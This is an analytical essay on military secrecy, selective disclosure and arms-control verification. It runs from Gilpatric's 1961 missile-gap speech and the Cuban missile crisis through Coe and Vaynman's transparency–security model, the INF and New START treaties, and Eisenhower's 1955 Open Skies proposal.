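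Ambiguity about military strength is particularly risky for a state with more than one kind of enemy. It may deter an opportunistic neighbour that would attack if it were sure the state was weak, but it may also lead a great power that fears hidden strength to attack preventively.

### What Washington revealed in October 1961

Khrushchev had also been bluffing from weakness, but he claimed strength openly. By late September 1961 American intelligence knew that he had few ICBMs. He was still pressing the Western powers over West Berlin, East Germany had built the Berlin Wall in August, and the Soviet Union had resumed nuclear tests in the atmosphere. On 17 October he told the Soviet Communist Party's congress that he would no longer insist on a Berlin settlement by the end of the year, and that the Soviet Union would soon test a 50-megaton bomb.

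Four days later the US deputy secretary of defense, Roswell Gilpatric, spoke to business leaders in Hot Springs, Virginia. He said the United States had 600 heavy bombers, many more medium bombers that could reach the Soviet Union, six Polaris submarines carrying 96 missiles, and dozens of ICBMs. Including short-range weapons, the country had tens of thousands of vehicles that could deliver a nuclear warhead. Even after a surprise attack, he said, it could strike back at least as hard as the Soviet Union could by striking first. He gave no number for Soviet missiles and did not mention satellites. He said only that the Iron Curtain was not so impenetrable that Americans had to believe the Kremlin's boasts.

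Kennedy approved the speech, but a deputy secretary delivered it, which made it official enough to be credible and less provocative than a presidential threat. It was meant to discourage Khrushchev from taking risks over Berlin and to reassure European allies who had heard for four years that the Soviet Union was ahead.

Within two days, the Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, told the party congress that Gilpatric had spoken with Kennedy's knowledge and that the threat did not frighten the Soviet Union. On 30 October the Soviet Union exploded its 50-megaton bomb, the largest any country has tested. Khrushchev had announced the test before Gilpatric's speech, so it cannot have been simply a response. He had also relaxed his Berlin deadline before the speech, so the speech does not explain that decision either.

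### Did the speech lead to the missiles in Cuba?

In May 1962 Khrushchev decided to send nuclear missiles to Cuba in secret, and in October an American U-2 photographed them. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (Morgan, 2023) reviews historians' explanations for his decision. One is that Khrushchev badly needed a success and, because of Gilpatric's speech, could no longer use the missile gap to intimidate. Morgan misdates the speech to October 1962, after the missiles had left for Cuba. Gilpatric gave it in October 1961, seven months before Khrushchev's decision.

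Khrushchev had few other ways to recover quickly. His advisers told him that the Soviet Union would need years to match American ICBMs. But it had hundreds of shorter-range missiles that could reach the United States from Cuba. *The Soviet Missile Base Venture in Cuba*, a CIA study completed in early 1964, reconstructs his reasoning and argues that this was the main attraction. It calculates that 40 launchers in Cuba would raise Soviet strategic missile strength against the United States by more than 60%, much faster than the ICBM programme could. It also notes that in the spring of 1962 American spokesmen kept saying that the balance of power favoured the United States, while Khrushchev complained that the West was acting from "positions of strength".

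Soviet leaders already knew the state of their own arsenal. The speech showed them that the Americans knew it too, and revealed it to everyone else. This destroyed the value of the bluff without changing the actual balance of forces. Gilpatric was only partly responsible for this effect, since the columnist Joseph Alsop had published the main finding in September.

Several other motives could have been enough to make Khrushchev consider the plan:

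| Explanation | Evidence for it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Defending Cuba | The failed American-backed invasion at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, CIA efforts to topple Fidel Castro, and large American military exercises | Conventional forces or a public treaty might also have protected Cuba |
| American Jupiter missiles in Turkey | Khrushchev's anger about them at the Vienna summit of June 1961 and afterwards | There were only 15, and they were obsolete |
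| Berlin | Early American suspicions, and the value of the missiles as a bargaining counter | Khrushchev never raised Berlin during the crisis |

Soviet evidence supports the first explanation more strongly than American officials did at the time. Notes of the meeting on 21 May 1962, when Khrushchev put the plan to the Soviet leadership, describe it as a way to help Cuba survive, but also as an offensive policy. In his memoirs, Khrushchev wrote that the missiles were meant to protect Cuba and also to even up the balance of power. He had reason to prefer the nobler motive in retirement, but the notes were written before the plan failed, and they also mention Cuba first.

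The historian Philip Nash has shown how much the missiles in Turkey mattered to Khrushchev, who spoke of them as an insult. They were there partly because Sputnik had led Washington to send missiles to Britain, Italy and Turkey to restore its allies' confidence. Khrushchev's missile boasts added to the allies' fears, so the bluff that Gilpatric helped expose had already contributed to one of Khrushchev's own grievances. In his 1971 book on the crisis, *Essence of Decision*, Graham Allison thought Berlin was Khrushchev's most likely motive, but historians have since largely dropped this view for lack of evidence.

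Morgan ranks the defence of Cuba and the missile imbalance as the two main motives. Sergey Radchenko, a historian of Soviet foreign policy, thinks Khrushchev may not have separated his motives, since missiles that protected Cuba also narrowed the gap with the United States. Gilpatric's speech seems to have made the imbalance more urgent. Without it, the Soviet Union would still have been far behind in missiles, Castro would still have been in danger, and American missiles would still have been in Turkey.

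The speech also failed to convince Khrushchev of American resolve. Kenneth Absher, who worked on the CIA's Cuba estimates in 1962, writes in *Mind-Sets and Missiles* (2009) that Khrushchev still thought Kennedy was weak despite American statements about nuclear superiority. The CIA study concludes that American restraint at the Bay of Pigs, in Berlin and in Laos encouraged him, and it attributes the rest of his misjudgment to wishful thinking. Khrushchev learned that the United States could win a nuclear exchange, but he still misjudged what it would risk to get the missiles out of Cuba and expected Kennedy to accept them as an accomplished fact.

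### Why a rising power keeps secrets

China, like the Soviet Union, has had to choose whether to show a force that is growing but still behind. Political scientist Oriana Skylar Mastro asked why Beijing keeps its military so opaque when, according to standard theory, hidden information makes war more likely. She studied more than 100 authoritative Chinese sources and found reasoning that fits what she calls the vulnerability hypothesis.

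The Chinese argument for secrecy assumes that the United States is dangerous because it is a declining leading power with reason to act before China catches up. Openness during that period would therefore make war more likely, as in Bas and Coe's model of a rival that watches and waits. Chinese writers also argue that transparency helps an opponent plan operations, and that only the strong can use it to deter. Her sources show how Chinese strategists justify secrecy, but it is harder to tell whether the argument drives policy, because a government that kept secrets out of habit, or to protect its officers from scrutiny, would also find it useful.

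According to a US National Defense University study, Chinese officials have made a related claim that weaker countries should not have to meet American standards of openness. Neither side had an objective measure of transparency, so the study developed a method for comparing countries.

The vulnerability argument implies that China should reveal more as it grows stronger. Kardon (2010), in *China's Emerging Debate on Military Transparency*, thought this was beginning to happen, and that the reasoning that had once favoured secrecy now favoured openness as a tactic. China's recent practice partly supports this. In September 2024 it fired an ICBM into the Pacific after notifying the United States. At a parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025 it showed land-, air- and submarine-launched nuclear missiles together for the first time, along with new anti-ship missiles, laser weapons and underwater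 drones.

China remains secretive about numbers. A government white paper on arms control in November 2025 repeated China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first and to keep its arsenal at the minimum its security requires. It did not disclose how many warheads China has or plans to build, and Beijing has said little about the fields of missile silos in its deserts. SIPRI estimated the arsenal at 600 or more warheads in January 2025, compared with about 3,700 in the American military stockpile. China is therefore showing the weapons that look impressive and withholding the totals. Those totals would matter to a rival considering when to act, because they would show how far behind China still is or how quickly it is catching up.

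### Choosing which secrets to reveal

The same choice arises for individual weapons. Some capabilities lose much of their value once a rival knows of them, because the rival can find a countermeasure. Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long call these clandestine capabilities. But a secret weapon cannot deter anyone. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) illustrates this with Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a device that will destroy all life if anyone attacks, but an American general orders an attack before Moscow has announced it.

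Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that a long peacetime rivalry gives states reasons to reveal some secret military capabilities, which scholars had mostly assumed they would keep hidden. A state is more likely to reveal a capability if it could duplicate that capability by other means, and if it doubts that the rival can respond effectively.

The trade-off can be written as a simple condition. Let *V* be the political benefit of revealing a capability and *W* its value in a war. Let *c* be the chance that the rival finds a working countermeasure, and *r* the chance that the state can then replace what it has lost. Revealing is worthwhile if

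*V* > *W* × *c* × (1 − *r*)

Suppose *V* is 10 and *W* is 100. If the rival has a 50% chance of finding a countermeasure and the state has no replacement, the expected loss is 50, which is more than *V*, so the state should keep the capability secret. If the rival's chance is 20% and the state has a 70% chance of replacing the capability, the expected loss is 6, which is less than *V*, so the state should reveal it.

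Green and Long's evidence comes from the US Navy's efforts to hunt Soviet submarines during the Cold War, using listening devices on the seabed, patrol aircraft and its own quieter submarines. If the Navy kept its success wholly secret, Moscow would feel safe relying on missile submarines that the Americans might be able to sink, but if it revealed too much, Soviet engineers could build quieter ones. John Walker, an American naval communications specialist who spied for Moscow from the late 1960s until 1985, helped Soviet leaders understand how vulnerable their submarines were, and later Soviet submarines were much quieter. In 1986 the Navy nevertheless published a strategy that openly described plans to attack Soviet missile submarines early in a war. The Navy revealed its aim but kept its methods secret, much as Gilpatric had announced a conclusion without mentioning the satellites behind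 it.

Disclosure can also help states other than the intended audience. In *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks*, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) debate the danger that a revealed technology will spread. The condition above omits this danger, which may outlast the political benefit.

Thomas Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* studies both when and how governments reveal weapons. Two of its cases are American stealth aircraft. The Air Force flew the F-117 in secret from 1981, and the Pentagon acknowledged it only in November 1988. A government that reveals part of a secret cannot be sure of keeping the rest. When the Air Force presented the B-2 bomber later in November 1988, it kept invited guests in front of the aircraft so that they could not see its exhausts, but journalists from *Aviation Week* hired a light aircraft and photographed the bomber from above.

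Crises give states further reasons to disclose military capabilities. According to Jensen's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a state may reveal a hidden capability instead of taking direct military action, to reduce the risks of brinkmanship, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield. In the last two situations, the state has an incentive to exaggerate, so a rival has reason to doubt the disclosure.

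A working demonstration is more convincing than an announcement, and Montgomery, who doubted that states could easily prove their good intentions, wrote in 2019 about demonstrations as a way to change how powerful others think a state is. But states can rig demonstrations. Mahnken's cases include the Homing Overlay Experiment, a series of US Army tests in which an interceptor tried to hit a dummy warhead in space, and succeeded in June 1984. American officials had earlier planned to blow up the target if the interceptor merely came close, so that Soviet observers would think it had hit. Congressional auditors concluded in 1994 that this deception had not affected the successful test, but Soviet analysts in 1984 had to judge from a distance whether the interceptor really worked.

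## Inspections and the limits of arms control

Soviet analysts had to judge the American interceptor from a distance because they had no right to inspect it. A treaty can give rivals that right, but states rarely sign treaties limiting their arms. This is odd, because two rivals that cut their forces in step could save money and keep the same balance of power. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, or 2.2% of its economic output.

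*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the fear of cheating only partly explains why states seldom agree to limit their weapons. A state cannot easily prove its resolve, but it can prove that it is not building missiles by letting foreign inspectors go wherever they like. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse such inspections because of a transparency–security trade-off, in which monitoring close enough to prove compliance may also reveal how to defeat the state being monitored. Inspectors who can confirm that a base holds no banned missiles can also tell their own air force how to bomb it.

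### Who can cheat, and how

In the model, state A worries that state B will arm. In each round, A either offers B a share of what they are disputing or takes a costly action, such as war, sanctions or a build-up of its own. If B accepts the offer, it decides whether to spend money on trying to build a new weapon. If the attempt succeeds, A finds out at once and has to make better offers from then on. If it fails, A may still detect it, and is more likely to do so if B has let inspectors in.

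Without a deal, B tries to arm, and A either tolerates this or responds with an arms race or war. B also keeps inspectors out. Coe and Vaynman point out in their online appendix that B does this to avoid helping A in a fight, not to hide its arming, which A expects anyway.

In an arms control deal, B agrees not to arm and A rewards it with better offers. B can cheat by arming secretly and hoping to finish before A notices, while A can use what it has learned about B to attack or outbuild it. The deal therefore has to be transparent enough that B expects to be caught if it cheats, and secure enough that A would rather keep the deal than exploit its knowledge.

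### The condition for a deal without inspections

Coe and Vaynman call a deal without inspections a closed deal. A has to rely on unilateral monitoring, such as satellites and spies. A closed deal is possible if and only if

*δ* × [*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *δ* × *λ* × (*W* − *P*) − *k*

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. Arming for one round costs B *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. *W* is what B can expect from then on if it has the weapon, and *P* is what it can expect if A catches it and the deal collapses. *δ* is slightly below 1 because the next round counts a little less than the present one.

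The left-hand side is what B stands to lose. *S* is the surplus, the total the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, and the most that A can use to reward B. *τ* is the chance that A detects a failed attempt. The square brackets contain the chance that A discovers B's cheating, either because the weapon works or because A detects a failed attempt.

Suppose the disputed prize is worth 1 a round and *δ* is 0.99, so the prize is worth 100 in total. A war would destroy 20 and leave A with 50 and B with 30, so *S* is 20 and *P* is 30. With the weapon, B could expect 80. Arming costs 1 a round and succeeds one time in five. B's temptation is then 0.99 × 0.2 × 50 − 1 = 8.9, and a deal is possible only if A would detect at least 31% of failed attempts.

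If A's satellites and spies would detect only 10% of B's attempts to arm, the two sides need inspections. Suppose inspections raise the detection rate to 50%, which is enough to deter B from arming in secret. B could still expel the inspectors and start arming, an option worth about 39 to it, so a deal has to leave B at least that much and A no more than about 61. If the inspectors' discoveries raise the value A expects from a war from 50 to 55, the deal survives. If they raise it to 70, no division of the prize satisfies both sides, because A would want more than 61.

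Coe and Vaynman draw three predictions from this:

- If A's own intelligence is good enough to deter cheating, the two sides make a deal without inspections.
- If it is not, but inspections would reveal little else of military value, they make a deal with inspections.
- If inspections thorough enough to deter B would also tempt A to attack or outbuild it, they make no deal.

### Why temptation alone does not prevent a deal

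Surprisingly, if inspections gave A no military advantage, the two sides could always make a deal, however much B wanted to cheat. B could open up until A was sure to catch any cheating. If B then cheated, it would arm quickly, and A would see this at once and respond with the same delay as it would have had without a deal. Neither side would be militarily worse off for having signed, and both would save money as long as the deal lasted. The monitoring would not have to be perfect.

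The proof assumes that B can make only modest progress in a round before A can react. If B in the example could finish its weapon in a single round, its temptation would be 48.5 and the most it could lose would be 19.8, so even perfect monitoring would not support a deal. The result therefore applies to weapons that take many steps to build, not to sudden breakthroughs.

### What makes the trade-off severe

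Coe and Vaynman compare two ways of stopping a state from getting nuclear weapons. One is to ban the production of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes. Reactors and enrichment plants are few, large and slow, and their output is hard to disguise, so inspectors need to visit only a few places. The other is to allow production but ban the assembly of the material into weapons. A small team can assemble a weapon quickly at any of many military bases and pass the work off as testing of ordinary explosives. Inspectors would have to search those bases, where they would also see much that is unrelated to the ban.

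The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Critics called this a loophole, but Coe and Vaynman think the same monitoring at the bases might have made the deal too dangerous for Iran to accept.

The amount of monitoring needed also depends on how many weapons are allowed. A state skilled in nuclear technology gains more by secretly going from zero bombs to ten than from 100 to 110, so a limit of 100 needs less monitoring than a complete ban. How much inspectors learn depends on the kind of state. They may learn a great deal where the army owns the relevant factories and also protects the regime, but little that outsiders could not find out anyway where private firms own the factories and a free press reports on the armed forces.

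### Iraq, 1990–2003

Iraq is a test case for the prediction that there will be no deal. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors searched the country for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. American intelligence agencies still concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that the programmes continued. They had almost no direct evidence, but they did not expect any because Iraq was so good at hiding things. The US Air Force had reasoned the same way about Soviet missile sites it could not find.

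The inspections that could have settled whether Iraq was hiding weapons programmes threatened Saddam Hussein personally, because the United States was trying to organise his overthrow. The CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and guarding him. Iraq obstructed inspectors almost entirely at places like these, and on captured tapes Saddam and his officials discuss the danger to the regime.

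Coe and Vaynman take much of this evidence from a 2018 article by Gregory Koblentz. The article conflicts with the view behind Baliga and Sjöström's model, in which Saddam wanted his enemies to wonder whether he was armed. Koblentz found no evidence that Saddam was trying to deter Iran in this way, and a good deal of evidence against it.

The case that fear of spying kept inspectors out is strong. Coe and Vaynman's further claim, that there would have been no war in 2003 without the trade-off, is less secure because it depends on Washington having wanted to remove Saddam mainly because of his weapons. If Washington had other reasons, even perfect inspections might not have satisfied it.

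### Between the world wars

In the 1920s and 1930s, the great powers discussed limits on all their forces but agreed only on warships. The Washington and London naval treaties limited the size, total tonnage and guns of large ships, and did not provide for inspections. A battleship takes years to build, usually in full view, and the British Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or measuring guns.

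Armies and air forces were harder to count from outside, since a state could quickly turn conscripts and civilian aircraft to military use. Inspectors could count them, and had done so in Germany under the Treaty of Versailles. But Britain would not accept inspectors at home because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. It had promised in the Locarno treaty to defend France against Germany, and it worried about what France would think. A minister warned that inspectors would see the "bareness of the cupboard". The United States similarly worried that Japan would learn how weakly the Philippines were defended.

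Coe and Vaynman also considered whether the powers were trying to ban offensive weapons and keep defensive ones. They found little sign of this in conference transcripts or in internal British and American discussions. Their own explanation fits better, but it covers only how states reach agreements. The naval limits lasted until the mid-1930s, when new governments in Germany and Japan openly abandoned them.

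### The Freeze and SALT I

In the Cold War, both superpowers understood the trade-off early. A 1951 CIA paper noted that more thorough inspections would make it harder for Moscow to hide things but would also be riskier for the United States. The Soviet Union usually refused inspections on its own territory and called them espionage. It accepted them in Antarctica in 1959, where it had few military secrets to protect, so it does not seem to have objected on principle. In 1963 the two sides banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which can be hard to tell from earthquakes with distant instruments, because they could not agree on inspections.

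Coe and Vaynman use two sets of talks to test how better unilateral monitoring affects agreement. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on both sides' missiles, bombers and missile defences, with inspections. Moscow refused, and American officials privately decided that they could not accept Soviet inspectors either, because the inspectors might learn about warhead design. The later Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced SALT I, which did not include inspections. It limited silos and submarines, which satellites could count, instead of the missiles themselves.

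The paper attributes the change to spy satellites, but the comparison supports this less clearly than the paper suggests. Its appendix dates SALT I to 1979, the year of SALT II. The two sides signed SALT I in 1972, only eight years after the freeze proposal, and American satellites had been photographing Soviet missile sites since 1960. The pictures did improve, and negotiators learned to set limits on things the pictures could show. But the Soviet Union had another reason to refuse in 1964, which the paper mentions in a footnote. A freeze would have left it behind in numbers.

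### The INF talks

The negotiations over intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) make a better test, because the same two governments discussed the same weapons and failed at first, then succeeded. Soviet forces could hit much of Europe with these land-based missiles, and American forces in Europe could hit the Soviet Union. Satellites could not reliably count the missiles because their launchers could move at night.

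In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere" and the Soviet Union refused. American officials gradually realised that the same rule would let Soviet inspectors examine their stealth technology and radar. They nicknamed the proposal "Fruit Loops" because Moscow could have demanded to inspect the breakfast cereal's factory. The CIA recommended doing without on-site inspections.

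The hardest problem was a single Soviet factory that made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The two missiles looked alike from outside and had the same first stage. American engineers designed a sensor for the factory gate that measured the second stage through the missile's closed canister, so inspectors could tell the missiles apart without learning much else about the SS-25. The 1987 treaty included monitoring at one factory gate on each side, short-notice visits, and inspections to confirm that each side had destroyed its missiles. The Americans knew that Moscow could still hide some violations, but they judged the monitoring good enough.

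Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about inspections. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the chief of the general staff, Sergei Akhromeev, objected that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were, and "see all that shame". The politicians overruled him. They had come to think secrecy protected incompetent officers more than the country. By 1987 Soviet negotiators were offering inspections inside missile factories, which was more than the Americans wanted.

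Coe and Vaynman conclude that both sides had come to see the trade-off as mild. This may be right, but British ministers in the 1930s also feared that inspectors would discover weakness, and Coe and Vaynman count that as a severe trade-off. The cases differ in how leaders judged the risk, and a leader who badly wants a treaty will probably judge it to be small. The new sensor explains how the two governments could verify a deal, but not why Mikhail Gorbachev was willing to overrule his generals. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), gives domestic politics a larger role. According to New Books Network, she argues that the uncertainty created by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

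### How much the cases can show

Using inflation-adjusted data on countries' military spending, Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The trade-off therefore arose in some very expensive rivalries, but this doesn't mean it caused all that spending, because the rivals would have bought many of the same weapons under any plausible treaty. Costly rivalries also count for more in the figure, and the Cold War was the most expensive arms race in history.

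The cases differ in period, weapons and type of state, which makes it less likely that the explanation fits only one setting. But in all of them, somebody had proposed limits, so they cannot show how often rivals never begin to talk, or how often the trade-off is the reason. They also do not test the claim that a deal always follows when inspections are harmless, which would require a search for rivalries with no trade-off and no deal. Official complaints about spying are imperfect evidence, since a government may use them to reject a treaty it dislikes for other reasons. The United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have accepted, because it was confident that Moscow would refuse.

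Other scholars blame domestic politics, since hawks in Washington often demanded more monitoring than Moscow would allow. Coe and Vaynman reply that, without the trade-off between transparency and security, both sides could have adopted whatever monitoring the most suspicious faction wanted. This reply is convincing for hawks who really feared cheating, but not for those who opposed any agreement and cited verification as a respectable reason.

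Another explanation is that American leaders wanted nuclear superiority. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) argues that governments use arms control to seek advantage as well as disarmament and stability, and that the Nixon administration combined these aims in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Coe and Vaynman answer that even a government that wants superiority should prefer a treaty that preserves its lead, because it could then keep that lead at lower cost. But the weaker side would have to agree to the treaty. In the model, A can win B's consent with concessions on other issues, which the United States would have found hard to do in 1964.

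The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research organisation sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is reluctant to call out violations and act on them because it wants to protect the negotiating process. This challenges the model's assumption that A responds once it detects cheating. The history of the INF Treaty gives the sceptics some support. In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of testing a missile that the treaty banned, the 9M729. Russia denied it, and the United States did not withdraw until 2019. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda et al., 2026) reports that debris found early this year confirmed that Russia has fired the missile at Ukraine.

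### New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, took effect in February 2011. It allowed each side up to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads (those on long-range forces ready for use) and 700 deployed missiles and bombers to carry them. The two sides exchanged data on their forces, notified each other of changes, shared measurements from missile tests and inspected each other's bases. Both evidently found the inspections acceptable. Presidents Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin extended the treaty for five years in 2021.

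Russia refused to allow inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in New START in early 2023. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Putin said Russia would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and France and Britain joined future talks. Russia stopped sending data, and the United States then withheld its own.

The trade-off does not easily explain this. Russia tied the treaty to a separate dispute after tolerating the inspections for more than a decade. The war may still have made inspections seem more dangerous to Russia, because the United States was arming Ukraine and might have shared what American inspectors saw. But that is an inference from the theory, and Putin's stated conditions concerned American policy.

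The last data, from September 2022, put Russia at 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. The United States had 1,419, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. With Russia so close to the limit and no inspectors, the State Department could not confirm that Russia had complied in 2024. It thought Russia might have gone slightly over for part of the year but was highly confident that it had not done so on a large scale. Without inspections, American intelligence could therefore rule out a large violation but not a small one.

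In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's numerical limits for a year after the treaty ended. In *No Extension of the New START Treaty*, Schneider (2026) objects that the offer included no verification. President Donald Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but the treaty expired in early February 2026 without an agreement. In the podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. The US government has since rejected Putin's offer and called New START a "bad deal".

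### After the treaty

Both countries have warheads in storage that they could load onto existing missiles and bombers. The Federation of American Scientists estimates how many:

| | United States could add | Russia could add | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | Up to 400 | About 400 | Years for the whole force |
| Submarines | 400–500 realistically, 800–900 at most | 200–300 | Months |
| Bombers | Up to 800 | Hundreds | Hours to weeks |

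If both sides loaded all the warheads they could, their deployed arsenals could almost double, though the Federation of American Scientists thinks this very unlikely. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia could increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60%. Russia has said that it will keep to the New START limits for now, and the researchers think Russia is still below them. Their count of about 1,796 deployed Russian strategic warheads is above the treaty's limit only because it includes all the weapons that crews could quickly load from stores at bomber bases, whereas the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead. Using the same method, they count about 1,770 deployed American warheads in *United States nuclear weapons, 2026*.

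The end of data exchanges has already affected estimates. Outside analysts used to infer the details of Russia's forces from the treaty totals, and Kristensen and colleagues expect their confidence to fall every year without new data. In March 2026, US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, put the Russian arsenal at about 4,600 warheads, the first such figure the US government had published in more than thirty years. Kristensen and colleagues then raised their own estimate to about 4,400, largely because of this announcement. They also warn that the US military tends to favour worst-case estimates and that reports often repeat numbers from other reports. Five years ago Strategic Command predicted a significant increase in Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, which has not happened.

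Force plans have changed less than the flow of information, but they are also moving away from restraint. In 2025 Congress provided $62 million to start reopening missile tubes on American submarines that the navy had closed to comply with New START. The navy could begin this work from March 2026, though the Federation of American Scientists expects strong internal opposition. Britain, France and the United States have decided to enlarge their arsenals. Kristensen and colleagues connect these decisions to Russia's modernisation and its nuclear threats during the war in Ukraine. These began before New START expired, so the treaty's expiry cannot be the main cause.

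The federation thinks it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit each other's bases soon. It suggests that states could instead agree to let each other's satellites count launchers and bombers. Such an agreement would be close to what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, and it would have the same weakness as SALT I. Satellites can count missile silos but not the warheads on the missile inside, and both sides could expand their arsenals most cheaply by adding warheads to existing missiles.

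On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards arms limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). China has long refused to negotiate over its smaller arsenal until the other two make deep cuts, but Xi did not repeat this condition before the meeting. Even if China has dropped it, inspections would be harder for Beijing to accept than for Moscow, because Russia shared its warhead totals under New START for years, while China has kept its own secret.

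## Open Skies flights

A state that will not let inspectors into its bases might still let a rival photograph them from the air. At a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange "a complete blueprint of our military establishments" and that each then let the other photograph its territory freely from the air. The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, had just said that far-reaching disarmament would be possible only after the Cold War had ended and nations had enough confidence in each other. Eisenhower wanted inspection to come first and help create the confidence that arms cuts required. Both speeches are in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Geneva Conference*. The Soviet Union refused, but in 1992 Russia signed the Open Skies Treaty, which put much of the idea into practice.

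### The advisers and their motives

The idea came from a panel that Nelson Rockefeller, a special assistant to Eisenhower, convened at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia, in June 1955. The economist Walt Rostow chaired the panel, which called for free overflights and mutual inspection of military installations. In *Report of the Quantico Vulnerabilities Panel*, Corso (1955), an army officer, complained that the proposals were unrealistic and showed ignorance of communism or disregard for its basic principles.

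The secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, disliked the competition from Rockefeller. On 12 July Rockefeller gave him a booklet for the president titled "Psychological Strategy at Geneva". According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation Between the Secretary of State* and Rockefeller, Dulles replied that he was supposed to be the president's main adviser on foreign affairs. Rockefeller went to Paris anyway and discussed the overflights with Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; General Alfred Gruenther, NATO's commander; and Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament. They recommended the idea to Eisenhower by telegram two days before the speech.

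Eisenhower said the flights were meant to reassure people. Charles Bohlen, the American ambassador to Moscow, recorded in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet* that Eisenhower told Soviet leaders after the session that he wanted a first concrete step to protect people from the fear of surprise attack. Dulles gave the strategic reasoning a week later. He thought no state would start a nuclear war unless it was certain of escaping devastating retaliation, so flights that made surprise impossible could prevent such a war.

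Propaganda mattered too. The day before the speech, the British foreign secretary, Harold Macmillan, had warned Eisenhower that the Soviet slogan "Ban the Bomb" would win over world opinion. By Eisenhower's own account, in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council*, Khrushchev complained in Geneva that people at conferences made proposals they knew others would reject. Eisenhower looked him in the eye and said, "Take me up on my proposal." The publisher of *Open Skies*, a history of the episode by panel chairman Rostow, calls the speech a "stunning, if transient" victory for the president.

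The historian Marc Trachtenberg is harsher, arguing in *U.S. Arms Control Policy under Eisenhower* that the administration assumed the Soviets would refuse and that Dulles, in particular, treated arms control as public relations. But Eisenhower could have been sincere while also seeing that he would gain intelligence if Moscow accepted and goodwill if it refused. He also offered to accept the Soviet Union's own inspection plan if it accepted his, which went further than propaganda required.

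### Why equal access was an unequal trade

At breakfast on 20 July, Eisenhower told British leaders that the United States would lose nothing from mutual overflights because the Russians already knew where American installations were. He pointed out that the U.S. government's 1945 report on the atomic bomb contained a map of the Hanford plutonium works that was "a perfect bomber's map". The State Department's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the President's Breakfast* records the discussion.

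Suppose each side has 100 important military sites. The Soviet Union already knows 90 of the American ones, and the United States knows 20 of the Soviet ones. If overflights find nine in ten of the remaining sites, the Soviet Union learns of 9 more and the United States learns of 72. Both sides have the same right to fly, but the United States learns of eight times as many sites. Eisenhower said that the flights "would undoubtedly benefit us more than the Russians", as Trachtenberg notes.

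Photographs that reassured Americans could also show them what to bomb, which is the transparency–security trade-off. This mattered to the Soviet Union because American planning allowed for striking first with nuclear weapons if war came, and a first strike would succeed only if it prevented a massive Soviet reply. Khrushchev also had a bluff about bomber numbers to protect. The Aviation Day fly-past had taken place eight days before the speech, and overflights could have revealed, a year before the U-2 did, how few Bisons there were.

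Khrushchev's reaction was "100 percent negative," according to Bohlen. Khrushchev said the flights would only help the two intelligence services confirm what they already partly knew, and would leave armaments unchanged. Eisenhower reminded Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister, how valuable good aerial photographs of enemy positions would have been during the war. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed that such photographs were valuable in wartime.

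The Soviet government had suggested a different kind of inspection that May, with observers at places such as ports and airports. Khrushchev told Eisenhower that the observers were meant to reveal any forward movement of forces, and Eisenhower concluded that the Russians were preoccupied with land warfare. Americans worried more about a sudden bomber attack, and each government had designed an inspection that would warn it of the attack it most feared.

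Overflights probably would not have given much warning of a bomber attack. General LeMay, whose bombers would have carried out an American attack, said he could launch a surprise attack on the Soviet Union no matter how many overflights there were. Photographs can show bombers at their bases, but an air force that keeps them ready can launch them between overflights. Senator William Knowland feared that hundreds of Soviet aircraft would drop nuclear bombs on the United States during their "peaceful" reconnaissance. Dulles answered that the plan might need relatively few aircraft.

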